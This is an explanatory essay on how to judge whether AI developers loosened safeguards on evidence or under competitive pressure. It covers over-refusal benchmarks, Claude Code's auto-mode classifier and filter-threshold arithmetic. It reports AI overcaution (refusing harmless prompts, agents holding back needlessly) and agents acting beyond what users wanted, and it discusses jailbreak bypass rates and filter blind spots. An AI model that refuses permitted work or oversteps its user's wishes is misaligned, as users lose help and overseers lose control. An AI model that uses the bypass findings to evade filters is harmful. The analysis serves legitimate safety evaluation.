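# Was an AI safeguard loosened on evidence or under competitive pressure? How to tell

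## What gets loosened, and why the reason is disputed

AI developers sometimes loosen their models' safeguards, the limits on what the models will do, after release. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model, which had been diverting almost every biology question to a weaker model. Such diversions fell by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic added that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on dangerous material, but gave no figure. Outsiders could tell that the filter now stopped far fewer questions, but not whether more of the dangerous ones were getting through.

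Anthropic called the change an improvement. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), published by the news site The Next Web, called it a loosening, though it also described the change as a rewrite of the rules rather than a removal. Both may be right. "Loosening" is the more useful word because it means only that a model, or its developer, can now do something that it could not do before. It leaves open whether the change was wise and why it was made.

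### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers build some limits into the model itself by training it to decline certain requests. This training can go too far and cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. OpenAI gave an example in March 2026, when it released a new everyday model for ChatGPT. A user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began with a long account of what it could not do, including any calculation for hitting a real target at long range. The new model asked for the draw weight and the arrow's mass and started on the physics. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents the change as a response to users who had found the older model too cautious or preachy.

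OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports mixed safety results for the same release. On a set of deliberately hard conversations, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules on sexual content rose from 7.4% to 13.4%, and the share that broke its rules on self-harm rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. For non-violent crime, the share fell from 16.8% to 7.9%. OpenAI built the set from cases that its models were getting wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. When it tried the new model online, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and it relies on other safeguards in ChatGPT to catch sexual content. Because a new model differs from the old one in many ways, the scores alone cannot show whether the training that removed the archery lecture also caused the worse results on sexual content.

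Other limits are outside the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and flags any that appear dangerous. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Developers sometimes accept many false positives on purpose, and the probably harmless requests they block as a precaution make up the safety margin. A flagged request isn't always refused. With Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable model, and Anthropic calls this a fallback.

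A single figure about a classifier can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. It attributed the drop partly to a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop attacks that exploit them. The classifier may also have become more accurate, but Anthropic could have allowed these searches with a classifier no more accurate than before.

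Developers can also loosen the rules on when agents, models that carry out actions on a computer, need a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. These prompts add friction, meaning delay to legitimate work. They also become less effective as people tire of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people keep clicking and stop reading. In August 2026, the company replaced most of these prompts with a classifier by default for new sessions on several of its paid plans.

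This time the developer did publish evidence about the risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue explains only part of the human failure, since testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. They were in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than a programmer at work. But if the result is roughly right, users are safer even though Claude now does more without asking, so loosening a safeguard does not always increase danger. It can also be good business. The same announcement reports that users of the new mode at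 business customers ship about 25% more code changes.

The last kind of safeguard binds the developer. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do at each level of danger. Many of the rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, arguing that less careful rivals would pull ahead. Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of the protections already in force. Loosening a promise typically changes what the developer may do later,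 and it may change nothing at the time. The frameworks can also change quickly, and Anthropic lists three further versions of its own between that February and the end of May.

### Three questions about a loosening

People who argue about a loosened safeguard tend to conflate three questions: whether the facts justified the change, whether those facts caused it, and whether it would have happened if the developer had no rivals.

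Philosophers have a standard way of separating the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the reasons that favour an act from the reasons for which someone does it, using the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be her reason for introducing it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That motive is no argument for or against the tax, because the effect on children's health is the same.

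A reason can also explain an act without justifying it or motivating the person who did it, and competition can easily be a reason of this kind. Suppose a competitor releases a model with fewer biology blocks, customers start to complain, and a developer orders a review of its own filter. The review finds that nearly everything the filter stops is harmless, and the developer narrows the filter because of that finding. The finding justified and motivated the change, but nobody would have reviewed the filter without the competitor. A journalist who uncovers the competitor's role has therefore not shown that the safety case was a pretext. The absence of rivals would not show that a developer acted on evidence either, since a monopolist can drop a safeguard merely because its customers dislike it.

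What rivals offer can be part of the evidence for loosening a safeguard. If another company's model already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, blocking that help in one's own model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. The risk a model adds beyond some baseline, such as the models rivals already offer, is called marginal risk. When rivals' models are the baseline, a company that cites marginal risk is making a factual claim about the same competition that critics suspect of driving its decision.

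It is also fairer to judge a developer's decision to loosen a safeguard by what the developer knew, or could have found out, at the time than by what happened afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Judith Thomson's example of a person who flips a light switch at home and, through a coincidence no one could have foreseen, badly burns a neighbour. She ought not to have flipped the switch given all the facts, but she was free to given what she knew. In the opposite case, a developer removes a filter without testing anything and no harm follows. It would be odd to call that decision justified because the developer was lucky.

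Setting justification against motive gives four cases, here with a filter that a developer narrows.

| | The facts justify the change | The facts do not justify the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer acts on what it takes the evidence to be** | Evidence-driven recalibration: sound tests show that the filter blocks mostly harmless requests, and the developer narrows it for that reason | Sincere mistake: a faulty test makes a needed filter look useless, and the developer narrows it in good faith |
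| **The developer acts because the safeguard costs it customers, time or position** | Right change, wrong reason: the developer wants its customers back, and the filter was in fact too wide | Pressure-driven relaxation: the developer wants its customers back, and no new facts support the change |

Real decisions will often involve both motives, so evidence-driven recalibration and pressure-driven relaxation are better read as the ends of a scale than as two separate rows, although most of the public argument treats them as the only possibilities. An internal message about lost customers is evidence of the developer's motive, but very little evidence that the filter was too wide. A good test result can help show that the filter was too wide, but it reveals little about motive, particularly if the developer ran the test after making the decision.

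The motive matters even if the change was right, mostly because it helps predict whether the developer's next change will be right. If a developer loosened a filter to win back customers and happened to be right, nobody has grounds to expect that it will be right again.

### Changes of values

Developers sometimes loosen a safeguard because they have changed their minds about what matters, not because of new evidence or competitive pressure. For example, a developer may come to think that adults should decide for themselves what to read or talk about, and relax a limit even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

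OpenAI has argued this way about its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) embraced what the company called intellectual freedom, and held that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion so long as the model does no significant harm. The model was still forbidden to give detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI's reason was that progress depends on the free exchange of information, which is a view about what is worth protecting rather than a measurement of danger. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) returned to the theme, saying that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

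A reason based on values is hard to check because no experiment can refute a value. It is also convenient for a company, since the same change often both respects users' choices and increases usage. But a value usually comes with factual premises that can be tested against evidence. For example, "adults should decide for themselves" relies on the premises that the user is an adult and that any harm will fall mainly on that user. Outsiders can also watch whether the developer keeps to the principle when doing so would lose it money.

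### The positions in the dispute

Developers mostly present a loosening as the repair of a fault, so that OpenAI writes of "unnecessary refusals" and Anthropic of false positives.

Critics say companies are giving way to competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing conditions that depend on competitors. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". The institute is a party to the argument. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share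 its worries. That is a reason to read the grades with care, but anyone can check the finding about the pledges against the published frameworks.

A third camp thinks the motive doesn't matter. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, asks people to judge each change "on the merits", without presuming that change as such is either bad or fine. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) grants that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that rigid promises can commit a company to things that turn out to be bad for safety. He has an obvious stake, having pushed for the change for about a year. His standard is still reasonable, but the public can apply it only if they have the evidence. Under the new framework, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

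## Measuring what over-refusal and friction cost

People who argue for loosening a safeguard usually start with the harmless questions it blocks and the work it delays. Researchers have measured refusals since 2023, mostly by writing prompts that look dangerous but aren't and counting how many a model refuses.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand. A typical one asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs.

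Much of this came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model. After Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their results, and others complained too, Meta dropped those instructions. Outright refusals of harmless prompts fell to 14%. The model still never fully answered an unsafe prompt, though the number it partly answered rose from one to five out of 200. Outsiders could check both sides of this loosening, at least roughly. (Röttger and colleagues warn that their unsafe prompts are not a full test of safety.)

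*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write harmful prompts and reword them into harmless ones, and three others to vote out any that still seemed harmful. That left 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmless prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo showed a similar pattern. The first version refused 57% of the hard set and the last one tested refused 13%, but that last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. On this evidence, a developer that cut refusals was probably giving up some safety.

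### The audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about demographic groups, producing more than 7.1 million responses. Two further models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely.

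On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas put over-refusal at anywhere from 0.26% to 40.70%, depending on the model. (Their appendix lists 22 models and a few lower rates, down to 0.04% for Mistral-7B.) The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, with a p-value of 0.89, so knowing one rate told them almost nothing about the other. These five models give an idea of the spread:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
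|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on the last row. Airavata, a small Indian model, does badly on both measures and refuses almost four times as many harmless prompts as any other model in the audit. Without it, the correlation in the appendix's OR-Bench figures is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. Both point towards the familiar trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmless prompts help less with harmful ones. With only about twenty models, neither is clearly different from zero. The audit shows a much looser link than Cui and colleagues found, but it doesn't show there is none.

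The judges are a second weak point. They agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.356). On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second. The judges disagreed mostly over answers that gave some help along with warnings. One author checked 50 disagreements by hand and sided with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. If the judges gave different labels each time, both counts can be right only if the check used coarser labels. For anyone assessing a loosening, the disagreement about harm matters more than the headline correlation, because a developer can show quite convincingly that refusals fell while its evidence that harm didn't rise may depend on which judge it picked.

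Even without the correlation, the audit shows that a model can have low rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance, at least on these English-language prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refuses few harmless prompts and answers few harmful ones, and Qwen-2.5-32B does better, refusing 0.17% of harmless prompts and answering 0.00% of harmful ones. So a developer whose model refuses far more harmless prompts than these do can often cut over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance.

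The correlation doesn't show that any particular cut was safe, because it compares models that different companies trained in different ways, rather than tracking what happens when one company makes one model less inclined to refuse. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to refuse harmful prompts and tested them during training. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together. By the time two of the models were refusing more than 90% of the harmful prompts, they were also refusing more than 20% of the look-alikes.

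Their explanation is that training a model on one prompt also shifts its response to any other prompt it processes in a similar way. These models processed harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes similarly, and ordinary safety training did nothing to separate them. Undoing some of that training would presumably reduce refusals of both. Lu and colleagues instead added an earlier stage of training that teaches the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and they report less over-refusal with most of the safety intact. Either method could lower the refusal rate, so the rate alone does not show which one a developer used.

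### Refusals that depend on wording

A model that refuses 5% of harmless prompts may be refusing one kind of request every time, or it may be reacting to how people phrase their requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took about 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, generated five rewordings of each and kept those that passed automatic checks. Of the roughly 10,000 resulting prompts, Mistral 7B refused 499 and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, about 5% each, so the two models are equally cautious by the usual measure.

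For each refused prompt, they then found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered, and scored how differently the model had processed the refused and answered prompts. About 41% of Mistral's refusals were sharply inconsistent with its answers to similar prompts, against 0.4% of Qwen's. I would not rely on the exact percentages.

The score combines several internal signals with a cutoff that the researchers chose. A rewording only had to loosely resemble its original, so some pairs may differ in meaning.

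Whether a model refuses an ordinary consumer question can depend on the wording. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) covers requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other local services. In one of its three set-ups, the models never refused when the wording asked for a list, but they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes when the wording was about advice or trust. A model can also respond differently to the same wording. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent each refused prompt back to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of these prompts drew both refusals and answers.

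If refusals of harmful prompts flip as easily, they offer little protection, because someone determined to get an answer will try again, while an honest user may give up. Unstable refusals also make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If a developer tests a loosened model on a new set of prompts, or on only one wording of each, any change in the refusal rate may come from the wording rather than the loosening.

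### A cause in the training data

Röttger and colleagues suspected that models were reacting to words such as "kill" without accounting for the rest of the sentence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to stock phrases in safety training data. A typical example pairs a harmful request with an answer that opens "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why. Kim and Kim trained copies of the same model on different parts of that answer.

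Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the apology and the explanation together, and with 71% with the explanation alone. Removing the apology left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test, raised it from 2% to 6% on another, and barely changed the average across four sets of adversarial prompts. When the explanations named the specific danger in the request, the model complied with 80% of the harmless prompts.

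Two further experiments help explain why. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, compliance with the harmless prompts fell to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. So a fixed opening can itself reduce compliance, apparently because the model learns to attach it to surface features of the request. They then added the refusal sentence only to training examples containing a chosen word. When the word was "money", compliance with harmless questions about money dropped from 60% to 36%, while compliance on most other topics changed much less.

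These were small models with only 256 safety examples each, so the result may not carry over to a commercial model. But it suggests that some over-refusal is a by-product of how developers write their training data and adds almost no safety. Removing that over-refusal would be the kind of repair that developers usually claim to be making.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents cause a different kind of friction, since an agent that asks before each command can interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the classifier that now approves most commands in Claude Code, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic.

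That approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. The study with planted commands is better evidence. Its testers caught few of the planted commands to begin with, and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habit weakens this safeguard. Approving is nearly always the right answer, so users stop reading the prompts and can miss the rare dangerous command, whose prompt looks like all the others. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and about half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything through. A fair assessment has to count the protection the prompts give in practice, which is much less than they would give a user who read every one.

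The classifier works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

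Some of those 52 cases are in the set because an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught them. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic's launch note, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. The change probably made users safer if they had previously approved every action without checking it, but it may not have for the careful minority.

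Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

The argument from habit needs some care, because it could justify dropping any safeguard that people find annoying. Here the developer replaced the safeguard with another and published the new one's error rates. It could also have asked users less often and about more important things. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they haven't stopped reading everything.

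Agents also hold back without any prompt or filter. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of whether workplace agents know when to act, found that models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of those where they should have stopped. Nearly half of its scenarios target excessive caution, so the rate of holding back would probably be lower in an ordinary office.

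### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate counts every refusal equally, even though their consequences differ. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way and loses one attempt. In automated biology research, where a language model runs a chain of design tools, a refusal at any step can end the whole job. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating risky prompts from harmless ones but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the riskier prompts.

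People can disagree about which prompts are harmless. Weidener and colleagues sorted their prompts by the organism or toxin involved, but a scientist may study a dangerous toxin in order to block it. Still, Röttger and colleagues think some needless refusals are reasonable if they make a model significantly safer.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all harmless prompts on one benchmark, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. People who deal with crime in their work can face a similar problem. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that several small models refused more requests about sexual offences when the prompt identified the user as a lawyer or a supreme court.

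Benchmark prompts also don't resemble ordinary traffic, because researchers choose them for being likely to provoke a refusal. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. Results also depend heavily on which prompts are chosen. Llama-3-8B refused 69% of Cui and colleagues' hard set but 11% of the OR-Bench prompts in the audit. By contrast, Jordan found in August 2026 that current models had nearly stopped refusing the prompts in the classic test sets, so a good score on those sets is now weak evidence of how a model handles newer or more specialised requests.

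To estimate how many people a safeguard wrongly turns away, someone has to sample real use and check which of the blocked requests were harmless. Developers have that data but rarely publish it. Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode is a figure of this kind, but it is based on use by the company's own employees, whose work may differ a good deal from its customers'.

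## A better filter or a lower bar: the arithmetic of loosening

Even an accurate count of wrongly blocked requests covers only one of a filter's two errors. To decide whether to loosen the filter, a developer also needs to know how many harmful requests get through and how much worse one error is than the other. Signal detection theory gives a way to combine all three.

### When to block a request

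Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Blocking the request does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × Cb, where Cb is the cost of blocking a harmless request. Allowing it does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing it is p × Ch, where Ch is the cost of allowing a harmful one. The developer should block when allowing would cost more, which is whenever p is greater than

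p* = Cb / (Cb + Ch)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the short form used here, which assumes that correct decisions have no cost. Costs can be measured in units other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Because only the ratio of the two costs matters, someone has to judge how many wrongly blocked questions are as bad as one missed harm, but doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe.

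If the answer is 10,000, then p* is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and the filter should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same logic, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company widened the model's safety margin for cybersecurity so that fewer harmful requests would get through. A filter can therefore be set correctly even if nearly everything it blocks is harmless.

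(The wording can confuse, because a higher p* means a lower bar. When p* rises, a request can look more dangerous than before and still get an answer.)

### Moving along the curve or improving it

Filters make errors because some harmless requests look like harmful ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Any cutoff between 10 and 40 misclassifies some patients. Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but also wrongly flags more healthy people.

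Plotting the share of diseased eyes caught against the share of healthy eyes flagged, for every possible cutoff, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A content filter also has an ROC curve, with harmful requests in place of diseased eyes and harmless requests in place of healthy ones.

A new cutoff moves the filter to another point on the same curve of correct detections against false alarms. Swets and colleagues give invented but plausible figures for mammograms. A clinic that follows up every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If it lowers the cutoff to 2%, with the same X-rays and equally skilled radiologists, it might catch 95 and falsely alarm 50.

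A better test has a higher curve. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists first read a set of mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer, based on their own ratings. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept finding 67% of cancers and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%. A developer with a better filter can likewise use the gain to reduce misses, wrongful blocks or both. Different models also have different curves, so one can beat another on both errors, as Qwen-2.5-7B beat Airavata in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

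Developers may choose a cutoff without calculating p*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters, set limits on false positives and then chose the cutoffs that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one set of ordinary single questions, for example, the filters could wrongly block no more than 5%. Swets and colleagues accept this method where false positives above some level would be intolerable. But it doesn't state how much weight a harm is given, and whoever sets the limit is in effect choosing how many harms to accept. If a product team asks for a lower limit on false positives and the filter is no better than before, more harmful requests will get through without anyone deciding to allow them.

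### An invented example

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its old filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The developer could replace it with a better filter that still catches 95% but wrongly blocks only 0.75%. Or it could lower the bar by making the old filter less strict, so that it wrongly blocks 0.75% but catches only 90%.

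| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 5 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Better filter | 5 | 7,499 | 7,594 |
| Old filter, lower bar | 10 | 7,499 | 7,589 |

Both changes cut false positives by 85%, but missed harms stay at 5 with the better filter and double to 10 with the lower bar. Someone who could count every block would see a difference of five in more than 7,500 and could not tell what it meant. The real 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks is the same kind of figure, so on its own it fits either change.

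Suppose, in this example, that missing one harmful request is as bad as wrongly blocking 10,000 harmless ones. Lowering the bar avoids about 42,500 wrongful blocks, but it lets through five more harmful requests, which are as bad as 50,000 wrongful blocks. The developer would do better to leave the old filter alone, even though it blocks about 526 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. The better filter avoids the same number of wrongful blocks without letting through any more harmful requests.

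Lowering the bar can still be the right decision. It would be here if a missed harm cost 8,000 instead of 10,000, because the five extra harms would then cost 40,000. For rare and severe harms, a developer may not know Ch to within a factor of ten, so either decision could result from an honest calculation or from one that somebody had nudged.

### Good reasons to loosen

The simplest reason for loosening a safeguard is that its filter has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To show this, a developer has to report both how often the filter misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both for four of Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to get the protected model to answer eight forbidden questions, and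 the researchers counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got detailed enough answers to more than five.

| Filter | Serious bypasses per 1,000 test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Reads each answer together with its question | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

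Between the first filter and the second, both columns fall by about half. Changing only the cutoff would have moved them in opposite directions, so the second filter appears to be on a better curve. From the third to the fourth, bypasses fall but refusals rise, and as Swets and colleagues point out, two such points can lie on the same curve or on different ones. Testers also found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious bypasses, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between any two filters.

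The choice of baseline affects how large the improvement looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* had reported a year earlier, a fall of 87%. The fall is about a third against the last-generation filter in their own comparison. The 0.38% was also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries.

A developer can also have good reason to keep the same filter but lower the bar, because its estimates of harm, benefit or misuse have changed. Marginal risk, for example, falls when the same help becomes available elsewhere. Anthropic makes this point in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak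 would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker no extra help and gets the lowest rating.

How common misuse is matters as much as how bad it is. Ling and Sheng show that doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect on the decision as doubling the cost of missing one. In the invented example, if only 50 of the million requests were harmful, lowering the bar would add 2.5 missed harms on average instead of five. That would cost 25,000, well below the saving. But a developer finds misuse largely through its filters, so its count leaves out whatever they miss. Misuse may also be rare because the filter deters people, in which case loosening it could make misuse more common.

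The loss from a wrongful block can also change. A doctor whose medical question is blocked loses more if the model would have given an excellent answer than a poor one. But a more capable model is likely to raise Ch too, so the developer has to estimate both again.

Finally, another safeguard may now catch what the filter misses. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model and later monitoring as further layers around Fable 5's classifiers. In the invented example, if a second layer stopped half of the harmful requests that got past the lower bar, the number missed would return from 10 to 5. But if every disguise that gets past the filter also gets past the second layer, the number stays at 10.

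Developers can measure this overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier models with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A developer that justifies loosening by citing a second layer could publish the same kind of comparison.

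### Adding lost revenue

Suppose the developer in the invented example finds that each wrongful block also loses it business worth 1 on the same scale, so it raises Cb from 1 to 2. The threshold p* goes from 1/10,001 to 2/10,002, almost exactly double, although no fact about safety has changed. Lowering the bar now appears to avoid losses of 85,000 and add losses of 50,000, so a change that was a mistake when Cb was 1 looks like a clear improvement. Adding just 0.18 for lost revenue would be enough to reverse the decision.

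This arithmetic is correct for a company that cares only about its own accounts, but it doesn't show that the loosening is justified for everyone it affects. If a blocked customer moves to a rival, the rival gains the payment that the company loses. If the customer goes without an answer, people do lose something, but a Cb that measures the value of the answer already includes what the customer would have paid for it. Elkan warns against a similar mistake, measuring different costs from different baselines. He found it in a widely used set of figures for bank loans, which counted the profit missed by rejecting a good customer as a loss but did not count the same profit as a gain when the bank accepted one.

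Lost business can still be evidence. If many biologists cancel their subscriptions, the developer has probably underestimated how much the blocks harm them, and raising Cb is a correction. The developer may also argue that its revenue pays for safety research, or that the customers it loses go to less careful companies. Either could be true, but the first is a claim about future benefits that needs its own evidence. The second is the marginal-risk argument for lowering Ch, and the developer would have to show that the other company's model would give the same help.

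Leaving out part of the harm raises p*, just as adding revenue does. A developer bears all of its own lost sales but perhaps only a small part of the damage from an attack on strangers. If it counted only a tenth of Ch, p* would rise about tenfold. This can happen without dishonesty, because customers complain every day while the harm may never have occurred.

### How much testing a low miss rate needs

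False positives are common, and the people affected complain. Misses are rare and usually go unnoticed, because a harmful request that gets past the filter looks to the developer like any other. To estimate the miss rate, a developer usually has to write or collect harmful requests and run them through the filter.

A small test with no misses is weak evidence that the true miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate. After 60 trials without a miss, the true rate could still be 5%. Lowering the upper end to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

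Comparing two filters is harder still. The developer in the invented example would need roughly 430 harmful test requests per filter to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, or somewhat fewer if it ran the same requests through both filters. A large company can run that many, so if it announces a large fall in blocks without giving a miss rate, the cost of testing is a weak excuse, though the company might have reason to keep some details of the test from attackers.

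The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the filter will face in use. Attackers break both assumptions because they try one approach after another, learn from each refusal and keep whatever works. Once someone finds and shares a reliable jailbreak, the miss rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100%, regardless of earlier test results.

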